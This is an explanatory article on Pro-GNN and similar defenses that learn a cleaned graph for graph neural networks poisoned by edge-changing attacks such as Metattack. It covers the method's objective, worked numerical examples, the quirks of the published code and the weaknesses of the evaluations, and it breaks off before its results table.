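# Pro-GNN and other defenses that learn a cleaned graph from a poisoned one

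## Poisoned graphs and how a defense is tested

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for network data, such as papers that cite each other or blogs that link to each other. It classifies each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbors, so an attacker can corrupt the information a node receives by adding a few false links. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed Pro-GNN, a defense that tries to undo the damage by learning a corrected network together with the classifier. Several later defenses take the same approach. How well these defenses seem to work depends heavily on how the attacker chose the false links, especially on whether the attacker knew about the defense.

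### Classifying nodes from a few labels

In a citation graph, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the label to predict is the paper's topic. Few of the papers are labeled. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labeled papers per topic, which was 5.2% of the papers in one of their graphs and 0.3% in another. The model predicts the topics of the unlabeled papers, whose text and citations are already in the graph during training. Researchers call this the transductive setting.

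The data consists of two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each of the N nodes, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Edges have no direction here, so A is symmetric. The feature matrix X has one row per node. When the nodes are papers, each row usually records which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper's text.

The standard GNN, and the undefended model in almost every test, is Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN). With two layers it computes

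$$f_\theta(X,A)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W_1)\,W_2\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

The formula first multiplies X by the weight matrix W₁, which turns each paper's words into a short list of numbers. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's list with a weighted sum over the node itself and its neighbors. The weight between nodes i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of neighbors of i plus one (the diagonal of D̃ holds these counts). ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer sums over neighbors again, so each node's result depends on nodes up to two steps away, and softmax turns that result into class probabilities. Training adjusts the weights θ = (W₁, W₂) to fit the labeled nodes.

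A small made-up case shows what one false edge can do. Suppose the model has reduced each paper's words to a single score, positive for "theory" and negative for "neural networks", and consider one round of pooling. Paper v has a score of +1. Its only neighbor is u, which also scores +1 and has no other links. Both counts d are 2, so v's pooled score is ½ + ½ = +1, and the model answers "theory". An attacker now links v to w, a paper with a score of −3 and one neighbor of its own. The counts for v and w become 3, and v's pooled score becomes

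$$\tfrac13(1)+\tfrac1{\sqrt6}(1)+\tfrac13(-3)\approx-0.26.$$

The answer flips to "neural networks", although no word of v has changed. If v had started with ten neighbors like u, the same false edge would have lowered its score only from about 2.2 to 1.6. Real models show the same pattern. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks against undefended models and found that nodes with many neighbors were misclassified only 5% to 28% of the time, while nodes with few neighbors were much easier to flip.

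### Poisoning and evasion

In the example, the model's weights stayed the same while the graph changed. This is an evasion attack, in which the defender trains on the clean graph and the attacker changes it afterwards. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes edges before the defender trains on the graph, so the attack can also corrupt the weights.

Poisoning is a two-level problem. Write A₀ for the clean adjacency matrix, which the defender never sees, and A for the one the defender receives. In the form that Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, use, the attacker solves

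$$\max_{A:\ \|A-A_0\|_0\le 2\Delta}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(X,A)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(X,A)\big).$$

In the outer problem, the attacker chooses at most Δ edges to add or remove. (The norm counts the matrix entries that differ, and each changed edge accounts for two.) In the inner problem, the defender trains on the resulting graph. For evasion, the defender trains on the unmodified graph A₀ instead, so θ* is constant and the attacker's problem is easier to solve.

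Papers usually state the budget as a perturbation rate, the number of changed edges as a share of the edges in the clean graph. On Cora, a citation graph with 5,069 edges, a rate of 5% allows 253 changes. The average Cora paper has about four neighbors, so an attacker who can make these changes anywhere in the graph could replace every neighbor of dozens of papers. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) argue that such budgets are too permissive and should be combined with a limit at each node. Most tests of graph-learning defenses have no such limit.

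In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) tested whether poisoning does its harm through the trained weights. They trained one set of weights on a clean citation graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed, then tried each set on both graphs. The clean-trained weights lost little accuracy on the poisoned graph, while the poison-trained weights did badly even on the clean graph. A defense against this attack therefore has to repair the graph before or during training. The test covers only one attack, and that attack was designed to disrupt training.

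Testing these defenses with poisoning also makes sense in principle, because evasion attacks are trivial to defeat in the transductive setting. Gosch and colleagues prove that a defender can store the clean graph during training and ignore whatever arrives later, which leaves the attack with no effect. Under poisoning, the defender never has a clean graph to store. Poisoning also did somewhat more damage to undefended models in tests by Ngo and colleagues. With one edge change per target node, the attack Nettack caused 27.8% misclassification on average under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning.

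### How Nettack and Metattack choose edges

The two-level problem can't be solved exactly in practice, because Cora has about three million pairs of nodes and each combination of changes would require a new training run. Practical attacks therefore take shortcuts, such as training and attacking a surrogate, a simpler model that replaces the defender's model, which the attacker may not know. Nettack and Metattack use nearly the same surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, which simplifies to softmax(Â²XW) with a single weight matrix W.

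*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which tries to get one chosen node misclassified. Nettack trains the surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keeps W constant. For each permitted edge change, it computes the target's new scores and the gap between the best wrong class and the original one. It makes the change that most favors the wrong class, and repeats until the budget runs out. This is fast because the target's scores depend only on nodes within two steps, and a formula updates them without recomputing the whole matrix. A "direct" attack edits the target's own edges, while an "influencer" attack may edit only those of other nodes. To make the changes hard to notice, Nettack rejects any edge that would visibly shift the distribution of neighbor counts across the graph. It can also edit node features, subject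 to a similar check on which words occur together, though tests of Pro-GNN leave the features unchanged. Nettack does not work on the inner problem, and is a poisoning attack only in the sense that the defender later trains on the altered graph.

Metattack, from the 2019 paper by Zügner and Günnemann, aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph, and it does account for the inner problem. It treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate. It trains the surrogate for 100 steps of gradient descent, then differentiates back through all of them to compute how a small change in each entry would affect the loss after training. The result is a "meta-gradient" with one value per pair of nodes. Metattack flips the sign for pairs that already share an edge, since the only possible change there is a deletion. It then makes the single permitted change with the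 highest value, retrains from scratch and repeats the process. The attacker has no labels for the test nodes, so the strongest version, Meta-Self, uses the surrogate's predictions instead. Changing 5% of the edges this way raised a GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, a larger dataset related to Cora.

About 80% of Metattack's changes on that graph were insertions, and most of the inserted edges joined papers on different topics. This matters because Pro-GNN looks for the traces that such edges leave. But the pattern does not fully explain the damage, since a simple baseline that uses the true labels to add edges between classes and delete edges within them raised the GCN's error only to 18.0%.

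Metattack also spreads its changes unevenly. The case study in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) found that at an overall rate of 20%, the rate among the labeled training nodes exceeded 100%, so there were more changes there than original edges. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) describes the same imbalance between labeled and unlabeled nodes. A graph that Metattack has poisoned at 20% is therefore heavily altered around the training nodes and closer to intact elsewhere. A defense that works on such a graph may fail when the same number of changes is distributed differently.

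### Transferred and adaptive attacks

Metattack alters a graph to mislead a surrogate model that contains no defense. When researchers run Metattack once, save the altered graph and train a defense such as Pro-GNN on it, they are using a transferred attack, which is computed against one model and reused against another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and optimizes the attack to defeat it.

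For example, a simple defense might delete every edge between papers with dissimilar text. A transferred attack will waste much of its budget on those edges, but an attacker who knows the rule will consider only edges that the defense keeps. If a defense instead adds a penalty to its training loss, the attacker can include the same penalty in the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues categorized 49 published defenses and found that virtually none had been tested by their creators against an attack tailored to the defense.

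The term "adaptive" covers attacks that take different amounts of effort to design. Ngo and colleagues use it for an existing attack that takes its gradients from the defended model, and they exclude attacks built to get around a defense's core mechanism. They want to measure practical situations, in which neither side knows the other's method. That seems a fair aim, because a real attacker will often know little about the system, and a transferred attack measures how a defense does against that attacker. It is much weaker evidence of how the defense would do against an attacker who has read the paper describing it.

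Even a strong adaptive attack cannot prove that a defense works. Define a model's robust accuracy at budget Δ as its accuracy on the worst graph within the budget:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\Delta)=\min_{A:\ \|A-A_0\|_0\le 2\Delta}\ \text{accuracy}\big(f_{\theta^*}(X,A)\big).$$

Robust accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any graph the attacker is allowed to produce. An attack finds one such graph, and accuracy on it is at least as high as that minimum, so every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack gives a loose bound, so high accuracy after an attack can mean either that the defense is good or that the search was poor. Better attacks can lower the bound. The evolutionary search in *EvA* (2025), for example, reduced accuracy on Cora-ML below what earlier attacks had reached, without any change to the models.

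A lower bound on robustness needs a proof, called a certificate. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, get one by splitting the edges into many groups, training a separate GNN on each group and taking a majority vote. An added or deleted edge can affect only one group, so a prediction that wins by a wide enough margin provably survives a given number of changes. With more than about 50 groups on Cora-ML, almost no connections remain within a group, and the method needs synthetic edges to be useful. The guarantee covers the voting ensemble but not an ordinary Pro-GNN model, for which the evidence comes from attacks.

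### The no-graph baseline and the test graphs

A classifier that uses only node features is certifiably robust to edge changes, because its predictions don't depend on the edges. An ordinary feed-forward network is one example. A GCN with every edge deleted is another, since Â becomes the identity matrix and no pooling takes place. A useful defense must beat this no-graph baseline, because if a defended GNN does worse, the defender would do better to discard the graph.

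Zügner and Günnemann made a GCN less accurate than a features-only classifier by changing just 5% of the edges in the Citeseer citation graph. A defense can therefore beat an undefended GCN on a heavily poisoned graph and still do worse than a classifier that ignores the graph. A comparison that leaves out this no-graph baseline can make a defense look more useful than it is.

Nearly all the tests use three citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and Polblogs, a graph of links between political blogs. The table lists the versions that Jin and colleagues used, which keep only the largest connected part of each graph. The last two columns give the accuracies they reported with 10% of the nodes labeled for training.

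| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | GCN on the clean graph | No-graph baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 1,433 | 83.5% | 62.1% |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 3,703 | 72.0% | 63.8% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 87.2% | 84.1% |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | none | 95.7% | 51.8% |

The gap between the last two columns is roughly what a GCN gains from the graph, and so roughly what a defense has to protect. It is 21 points on Cora but only 3 on Pubmed, so scoring 86% on a poisoned Pubmed graph is a smaller achievement than it seems. The blogs in Polblogs have no features, so Jin and colleagues used an identity matrix for X, which gives each blog only a unique tag. A classifier without the graph can learn nothing from these tags about unlabeled blogs, and its 51.8% is close to guessing between two classes.

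The floor also depends on the number of labels. Kipf and Welling, using 20 labels per class, measured 55.1% accuracy on Cora and 71.4% on Pubmed for a features-only network, against 81.5% and 79.0% for the GCN. The graph helps more when labels are scarcer, so a defense's margin over the floor means little unless the training split is known.

Several attack papers use Cora-ML, a graph with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Despite the similar name, it is a different graph from Cora, so results on the two are not directly comparable.

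These graphs are much smaller than those used in industry, and the computation that larger graphs require is a large part of why researchers still use them. When Ngo and colleagues tried a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, only three of their seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests its defense on ten graphs, which still include Cora, Citeseer, Cora-ML and Pubmed. It uses three non-adaptive attacks, including Metattack, and one adaptive attack.

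## How Pro-GNN learns a graph and a classifier together

Pro-GNN has to repair a graph without access to the clean version, so Jin and colleagues assume that clean graphs are low-rank and sparse, and that linked nodes have similar features. They chose these properties because real networks often have them and Metattack disturbs them.

### What Metattack changes in a graph

Each row of an adjacency matrix lists one node's neighbors. The rank of the matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. If ten nodes have the same neighbors, their rows are identical and together add at most one to the rank. Jin and colleagues expect a lot of this repetition in real networks, because nodes form communities whose members share neighbors. An edge to a distant community makes a node's row less like the rows of its own community, which tends to raise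 the rank.

Rank is a crude measure, since a faint irregularity counts for as much as a strong pattern. The singular value decomposition gives more detail. It writes the matrix as a weighted sum of simple patterns, each of rank one:

$$A=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

The weights σₖ are the singular values. Large ones correspond to broad patterns, such as a dense community, and small ones to fine detail. The rank of A is the number of nonzero singular values, and their sum is the nuclear norm, written ‖A‖∗. For a symmetric matrix like A, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

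Jin and colleagues ran Metattack at perturbation rates up to 25% and found that the singular values grew with the perturbation rate. The rank also grew on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, by at most about 14%. They then removed up to 250 edges from an attacked graph, about as many as a 5% attack on Cora changes. Removing Metattack's edges lowered the rank faster than removing original ones, but even the larger drop was only about 3%. They also compared the features at the two ends of each edge and found that Metattack tends to join nodes with larger differences.

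These measurements describe edges in bulk, so a 3% drop in rank after 250 removals does little to show whether a particular edge is false. Many original edges also look suspicious. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that about 20% of the edges in the clean Cora graph join papers on different topics, as do 26% in Citeseer. (They call the first graph Cora ML, but its node, edge and feature counts match those of the graph that Jin and colleagues call Cora.) Cora therefore has roughly 990 genuine cross-topic edges, while a 5% attack makes 253 changes. A defense that removed every cross-topic edge would remove far more real citations than false ones.

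Jin and colleagues did not plot sparsity, but simple arithmetic suggests that an attack barely changes it. Only 0.16% of the possible pairs of nodes in Cora share an edge. If four out of five changes are insertions, as Zügner and Günnemann found on Cora-ML, a 25% attack raises that share to only 0.19%. The sparsity assumption is still useful, because the low-rank assumption on its own fills the learned graph with small false weights.

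All of these measurements come from a single attack, Metattack. They show which traces it leaves when its objective does not penalize them.

### Earlier work behind the method

Pro-GNN combines two lines of research that had little to do with attackers. One is graph structure learning, in which the edge weights are trained along with the GNN. *Graph Learning-Convolutional Networks* (2018) put a graph-learning step and a GCN into one network, so that training could find the graph that worked best for the classifier. The method was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary data, and it generally beat GNNs with fixed graphs on seven benchmarks.

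*Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LDS, which learns a probability for every possible edge. LDS samples a graph from these probabilities, trains a GNN on it for a few steps, and then differentiates back through those steps to find how to change the probabilities to lower the loss. It updates them and samples again. If there is no graph to start from, LDS links each node to the nodes with the most similar features. Metattack uses similar mathematics to find edge changes that raise the loss. Jin and colleagues do not cite LDS, and Pro-GNN uses a procedure that requires less computation and does not differentiate through training.

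LDS also has no term that favors similar neighbors. *Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited* (2026) examined the graphs LDS learns from clean data and found that it gives up some feature smoothness for edges that help classification. On Citeseer, where LDS gained 4.25 points of accuracy in total, it gave 89% of the possible edges a probability below 0.01 and 4% a probability above 0.9. So even on a clean graph, the best edges for the classifier do not always connect similar papers. Pro-GNN's smoothness penalty discourages edges between dissimilar papers, whether or not an attacker added them.

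*Exploring Structure-Adaptive Graph Learning for Robust Semi-Supervised Classification* (Gao, Hu and Guo, 2019) presents the graph learning method most similar to Pro-GNN. The method adds penalties to the GNN's loss that keep the learned graph sparse, keep it a valid adjacency matrix, and make linked nodes similar. Pro-GNN uses the same penalties and adds the nuclear norm.

The nuclear norm comes from the other line of research, on estimating matrices from noisy data. Richard, Savalle and Vayatis (2012), in *Estimation of Simultaneously Sparse and Low Rank Matrices*, looked for a sparse, low-rank matrix S that stays close to a noisy matrix A. One application is graph denoising, where A is a graph with some irrelevant edges and some missing ones. They argue that both properties are needed because low-rank estimates are usually full of small nonzero entries, while methods that only enforce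 sparsity treat each entry separately and miss the overall structure.

They tested the combination on friendships at one university in a Facebook dataset, keeping the 10% of its 41,554 users with the most links. They flipped randomly chosen edges and scored how well each method told real friendships from false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With 5% of edges flipped, the combined penalty scored 0.9293 and the nuclear norm alone scored 0.9291, so adding sparsity made almost no difference. With 20% flipped, the difference was larger, with scores of 0.8997 and 0.8853.

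Richard and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. Let Ŝ be the estimate, A₀ the clean matrix, α the weight on sparsity and β the weight on the nuclear norm. If both weights are large enough relative to the noise, then

$$\|\hat S-A_0\|_F^2\ \le\ \Big(\tfrac{\sqrt2+1}{2}\,\beta\sqrt{\mathrm{rank}(A_0)}+\alpha\sqrt{\|A_0\|_0}\Big)^2.$$

Here ‖·‖F² is the sum of squared entries and ‖A₀‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. The bound is tight when the clean matrix has low rank and few edges, which is the formal version of Pro-GNN's first two assumptions. But the theorem assumes that the entries of the noise are independent and average zero. The noise in a poisoned graph is different because an attacker chooses edges jointly and for a purpose, so the theorem does not imply that the same penalties will find those edges.

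### The objective

Pro-GNN looks for a learned graph S and GNN weights θ that together minimize

$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}(\theta,S,X,Y_L),$$

where S must be symmetric and have all its entries between 0 and 1. The defender chooses the four weights α, β, λ and γ. Y_L stands for the known labels.

The term ‖A − S‖F² keeps the learned graph close to the one the defender received. Jin and colleagues justify it by pointing out that attackers try to stay unnoticed, so the poisoned graph should be mostly correct. Because the difference is squared, small adjustments add little to the penalty. Deleting an edge adds 2, since each edge fills two entries of the matrix, while halving its weight adds only 0.5. The term therefore favors weakening many edges over deleting a few.

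The ℓ₁ norm ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, which here is the total edge weight. Minimizing it pushes weak edges to zero. It does not distinguish true edges from false ones, because a unit of weight adds the same amount to the norm anywhere in the graph.

Pro-GNN penalizes the nuclear norm ‖S‖∗, the sum of the singular values, instead of rank, which is hard to minimize directly because it changes in whole-number steps. The penalty lowers all the singular values and sets the small ones to zero. Jin and colleagues see this as a further advantage because Metattack enlarges the singular values.

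The feature smoothness term measures how different linked nodes are. Written out, it is

$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\,\Big\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|^2,$$

where xᵢ is the feature row of node i and dᵢ is the total weight of its edges in S. (L̂ is the normalized Laplacian, D^(−1/2)(D − S)D^(−1/2), with the dᵢ on the diagonal of D.) Without the square roots, and with features that record which words a paper contains, an edge of weight 1 would cost exactly the number of words that appear in one paper but not the other.

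Jin and colleagues divide by √d so that the penalty does not depend on how many neighbors a node has, but this has side effects. The penalty for a false edge is smaller between well-connected papers. If two papers have 20 words each and none in common, the penalty for an edge between them is 40 when both have total edge weight 1, but only 10 when both have weight 4. An edge between two papers with the same 20 words still has a penalty of 5 if one paper has weight 1 and the other has weight 4.

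This term is useless on Polblogs, where each blog has a unique tag and every pair of blogs is therefore equally dissimilar. For such graphs, Jin and colleagues set λ to zero and call this version Pro-GNN-fs.

The last term, L_GNN, is the usual classification loss on the labeled nodes, computed with S in place of A. Including it means that Pro-GNN learns the graph and the classifier together. Earlier defenses cleaned the graph once, by a rule such as low rank or feature similarity, and then trained a GNN on the result. Jin and colleagues argue that such a graph may not suit the classifier, and in their test on Cora, the joint version did much better than the two-step version at low perturbation rates.

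The Pro-GNN paper also argues that the classification loss should help expose false edges, because the attacker is trying to raise that loss. This is only partly right, since the attacker wants errors on the unlabeled nodes and the defender can compute the loss only on the labeled ones. A GNN can fit its few labeled nodes well even on a badly poisoned graph, and a false edge that makes them easier to fit will lower the loss. Also, in a two-layer GCN, an edge whose ends are both more than two steps from every labeled node has no effect on the loss, so only the other four terms of the objective determine its weight.

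Those other terms matter because the labels are far too few to determine S. Cora has about three million pairs of nodes, but with 10% of its papers labeled, it has only about 250 labels. Without penalties, the method could fit those labels with almost any graph.

The ℓ₁ norm, the nuclear norm and the feature smoothness term are all at their minimum of zero when the graph is empty (S = 0). Keeping edges can lower only the other two terms, the distance to A and the classification loss. Jin and colleagues note that very large values of α and λ lead to the empty graph, so a Pro-GNN model with heavy penalties approaches the no-graph baseline.

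### Updating the graph and the classifier in turn

Minimizing over S and θ at once is difficult, so Pro-GNN alternates between them. It starts with S = A and random GNN weights, and then repeats these steps:

1. Take a gradient step on the smooth terms: S ← S − η∇ₛ(‖S − A‖F² + γL_GNN + λ tr(XᵀL̂X)), where η is the step size.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of S, subtract ηβ from every singular value, set any that fall below zero to zero, and rebuild the matrix.
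3. Move every entry of S toward zero by ηα, and set entries smaller than that to zero.
4. Replace S with (S + Sᵀ)/2 to make it symmetric, then set negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1.
5. Hold S constant and take τ gradient steps on the GNN weights θ.

The ℓ₁ and nuclear norms need separate steps because they have kinks. The absolute value |s| has no derivative at s = 0, which is exactly where the penalty should leave many of the entries. Ordinary gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across zero without landing on it. A proximal step avoids this by solving a small problem exactly. Given the current matrix Z and a penalty R, it computes

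$$\mathrm{prox}_R(Z)=\arg\min_S\ \tfrac12\|S-Z\|_F^2+R(S),$$

which is the best compromise between staying at Z and lowering the penalty. For a single number z and the penalty t|s|, the compromise has a simple form. If z is greater than t, setting the derivative s − z + t to zero gives s = z − t. If z lies between −t and t, the minimum is at s = 0. This operation is called soft-thresholding. Step 3 applies it to each entry of S. Step 2 applies it to each singular value, which is the exact proximal step for the nuclear norm.

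On Cora, Jin and colleagues tried β up to 5 but α only up to 0.064. The penalties act on numbers of different sizes, since no edge weight can exceed 1, while the largest singular values in their plot are several times that.

In the first pass, the distance term contributes nothing to step 1 because S still equals A. The first changes come from feature smoothness and from the gradient of an untrained classifier. As S moves away from A, the distance term pulls each edge back toward its original weight, and the pull is stronger the more weight the edge has lost. The false edges that the penalties have weakened most are therefore pulled back hardest. Their final weights depend on the balance among the five terms.

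The gradient in step 1 treats θ as constant, so it captures how an edge affects the current classifier but not how changing the edge would alter later training. LDS and Metattack account for this later effect, but they must differentiate through many training steps to do so. Pro-GNN instead repeats its updates, so the classifier adapts to the new graph in step 5 and the next graph update uses the adapted classifier.

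The method of taking a gradient step and then one proximal step per penalty comes from Richard and colleagues, who credit it to Dimitri Bertsekas. They preferred it to a parallel version that converges under mild conditions, because the parallel version needs more memory. Their setting also requires the loss to be convex in S, so that the search cannot get stuck at an S that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. A GNN's classification loss is not convex in S, so Pro-GNN is not guaranteed to find the best S, and two runs with different random weights can end with different graphs. The decomposition in step 2 takes most of the running time.

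### Two triangles and a false edge

A graph with six nodes shows what the two thresholding steps do. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, and so are nodes 4, 5 and 6. Each node also has a self-loop, an edge to itself, to simplify the arithmetic. The nodes in each triangle then have identical rows in the adjacency matrix, so the matrix consists of two blocks of ones. Its rank is 2, both nonzero singular values are 3, and the nuclear norm is 6.

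An attacker now links node 3 to node 4:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of nodes 3 and 4 no longer match those of their neighbors, and the rank rises to 4. The nonzero singular values are 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41, 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73, √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73 and 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59, so the nuclear norm is about 7.46. One edge has added two small singular values, similar to how Metattack enlarges the singular values of a real graph.

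Soft-thresholding at 0.75 removes the two small values and reduces the others to 2.66 and 1.98. All six nodes have the same sign in the pattern for 2.66, while the two triangles have opposite signs in the pattern for 1.98. The contributions of the two patterns therefore add up for nodes in the same triangle, so the weight between nodes 1 and 2 becomes 0.333 + 0.391 = 0.724. They partly cancel across the triangles, so the weight of the false edge becomes 0.666 − 0.209 = 0.457. The table also shows the result of then soft-thresholding the entries at 0.2.

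| Pairs | Original weight | Singular values reduced by 0.75 | Entries then reduced by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False edge 3–4 | 1 | 0.457 | 0.257 |
| True edges 1–3, 2–3, 4–5, 4–6 | 1 | 0.757 | 0.557 |
| True edges 1–2, 5–6 | 1 | 0.724 | 0.524 |
| No edge: 1–4, 2–4, 3–5, 3–6 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 |
| No edge: 1–5, 1–6, 2–5, 2–6 | 0 | −0.058 | 0 |

The nuclear norm step reduces the singular values, which weakens the false edge more than the true ones but also creates weights of about 0.19 between nodes that never shared an edge. The ℓ₁ step then reduces the entries, which removes those weights. The ℓ₁ step alone would leave the false edge as strong as the true ones, since all of them start at 1. Reducing the entries also brings the rank back up to 4, although the two extra singular values have shrunk to about 0.20 and 0.11.

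The tendency to fill gaps can also restore edges that an attacker deleted. If the attacker had deleted the edge between nodes 1 and 2 instead of adding one, reducing the singular values by 0.75 would bring it back with a weight of 0.29. The same process also creates false edges, and the matrix alone is not enough to distinguish them from restored ones.

The defense can help without removing the false edge entirely. In the earlier example of paper v, one false link lowered the pooled score from +1 to −0.26. If the true edges had a weight of 0.557 and the false one 0.257, the score would be about +0.46, and the model would again classify v as "theory".

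The thresholds here are much larger than in a single pass of the algorithm, where the step size η scales them down. But reducing the singular values by 0.75 also exactly minimizes ‖A − S‖F² + β‖S‖∗ for β = 1.5, so the third column shows where many small steps would lead if those were the only two terms.

Leaving out the self-loops changes the result. Pro-GNN starts from an adjacency matrix with zeros on the diagonal, and the GCN adds self-loops only later, when it pools. Without self-loops, two separate triangles already have full rank, 6, so a false edge cannot raise the rank, and it raises the nuclear norm only from 8 to about 8.29. Reducing the singular values by 0.75 then leaves the false edge with more weight (0.70) than the true edges (0.47 to 0.58). In two groups of ten nodes, each fully linked inside, the same reduction leaves the true edges with more weight (0.85 to 0.88) than the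 false one (0.69). The nuclear norm therefore works best on dense communities, but the average Cora paper has only about four neighbors. In sparser parts of a graph, Pro-GNN has to rely more on features and labels.

### The published code

Jin and colleagues released Pro-GNN as part of DeepRobust, a software library for attacks and defenses. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review with Jin as first author, the library offers seven graph datasets, eight attacks, and graphs that the developers have already attacked. Training a defense on one of these attacked graphs is convenient, but it always tests the defense against a transferred attack, which was not designed against that defense.

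Mujkanovic and colleagues followed the DeepRobust code when they studied Pro-GNN, and the procedure they describe differs from the Pro-GNN paper in several details. For example, the gradient step on S has momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of the previous one. An edge that has been losing weight therefore keeps losing it for a while after the gradient changes.

The code also adds 10⁻³ to each node's total edge weight in the smoothness term. This prevents division by zero when a node has lost all its edges, but it also tends to keep that node isolated, which is not obvious from the paper's formula. For such a node the resulting total, d, is 0.001, so dividing by √d multiplies its features by about 32, and the squared difference to any possible neighbor becomes very large. The gradient then pushes any new edge to the node back toward zero. While the node has no edges,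 the GCN classifies it from its own features.

Their description includes clipping the values to between 0 and 1 but omits the step that makes S symmetric. This step matters in the paper because Sᵢⱼ controls what node i receives from node j, and Sⱼᵢ controls the reverse. If only node i has a label, the classification loss can have quite different gradients for the two entries. Without averaging the two entries, S can become a directed graph in which a labeled node receives nothing from a neighbor that still receives information from it.

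These differences don't change the basic method, and both versions apply the thresholds in the same order. However, an implementation written from the paper's pseudocode may learn a somewhat different graph than DeepRobust does with the same settings, which matters when comparing results.

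## The authors' tests on graphs attacked in advance

In 2020 Jin and colleagues poisoned four graphs and trained Pro-GNN and five other models on them. On the most heavily attacked version of Cora, Pro-GNN classified 69.7% of the test papers correctly, compared with 47.5% for an undefended GCN. A classifier that ignored the citation graph got 62.1%, so ignoring the graph was enough to achieve about two thirds of Pro-GNN's 22-point gain over the GCN.

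### Test design

For each graph, Jin and colleagues randomly chose 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. An attack then changed the edges, and they trained each model on the changed graph. The paper reports the average test accuracy over ten runs. The main attack was Metattack, at perturbation rates from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. At 25%, it makes 1,267 edge changes to Cora.

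The Pro-GNN tests used Meta-Self, the strongest version of Zügner and Günnemann's metattack, on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs. Pubmed has almost 20,000 nodes, so to save memory and time the authors switched to an approximation called A-Meta-Self, which adds up the ordinary gradients from each training step instead of differentiating back through all the steps. Zügner and Günnemann had left A-Meta-Self out of their own main comparison because another approximation consistently did more damage. When they changed 5% of Citeseer's edges with A-Meta-Self, a GCN's error rose only from 28.5% to 28.6%, while Meta-Self raised it to 34.6%. A-Meta-Self did more harm on Pubmed, where it eventually lowered the GCN's accuracy by 12 points, but the Pubmed results still come from a weaker attack than the others.

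Two of the five competitors are ordinary GNNs: the GCN, and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbor. The other three are defenses:

- RGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a single list of numbers, and gives less weight to nodes with high variance.
- GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and then trains a GCN. It divides the number of words that two papers share by the number that appear in either, and deletes the edge if the result is below a threshold. For two papers with 20 words each, a threshold of 0.05 deletes the edge if they share at most one word.
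- GCN-SVD keeps only the largest singular values of the adjacency matrix, somewhere between 5 and 200 of them, and trains a GCN on the resulting low-rank matrix.

The ten runs probably repeat the training with new random weights on the same labels and the same attacked graph. According to DeepRobust's *Graph Dataset* page, the library's attacked graphs all come from one random split of the nodes, with one graph per perturbation rate, and the page refers readers to the Pro-GNN paper for the accuracy of various GNNs on them. If so, the standard deviations in the paper would measure random variation in training, but not how much the results would change with another split or another run of the attack. Zügner and Günnemann attacked five different splits and trained each model ten times per attack. Ngo and colleagues also used five splits, and cited earlier work in which the choice of split changed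 the ranking of models.

Jin and colleagues also tuned the defenses on the validation nodes but left the GCN and GAT at their default settings, so part of any gap between a defense and the GCN could come from tuning. Ngo and colleagues consider a test fair only if the undefended model gets the same kind of tuning.

### Accuracy under Metattack

The table shows accuracy in percent at the highest perturbation rate, 25%. The last two columns give Pro-GNN's lead in percentage points.

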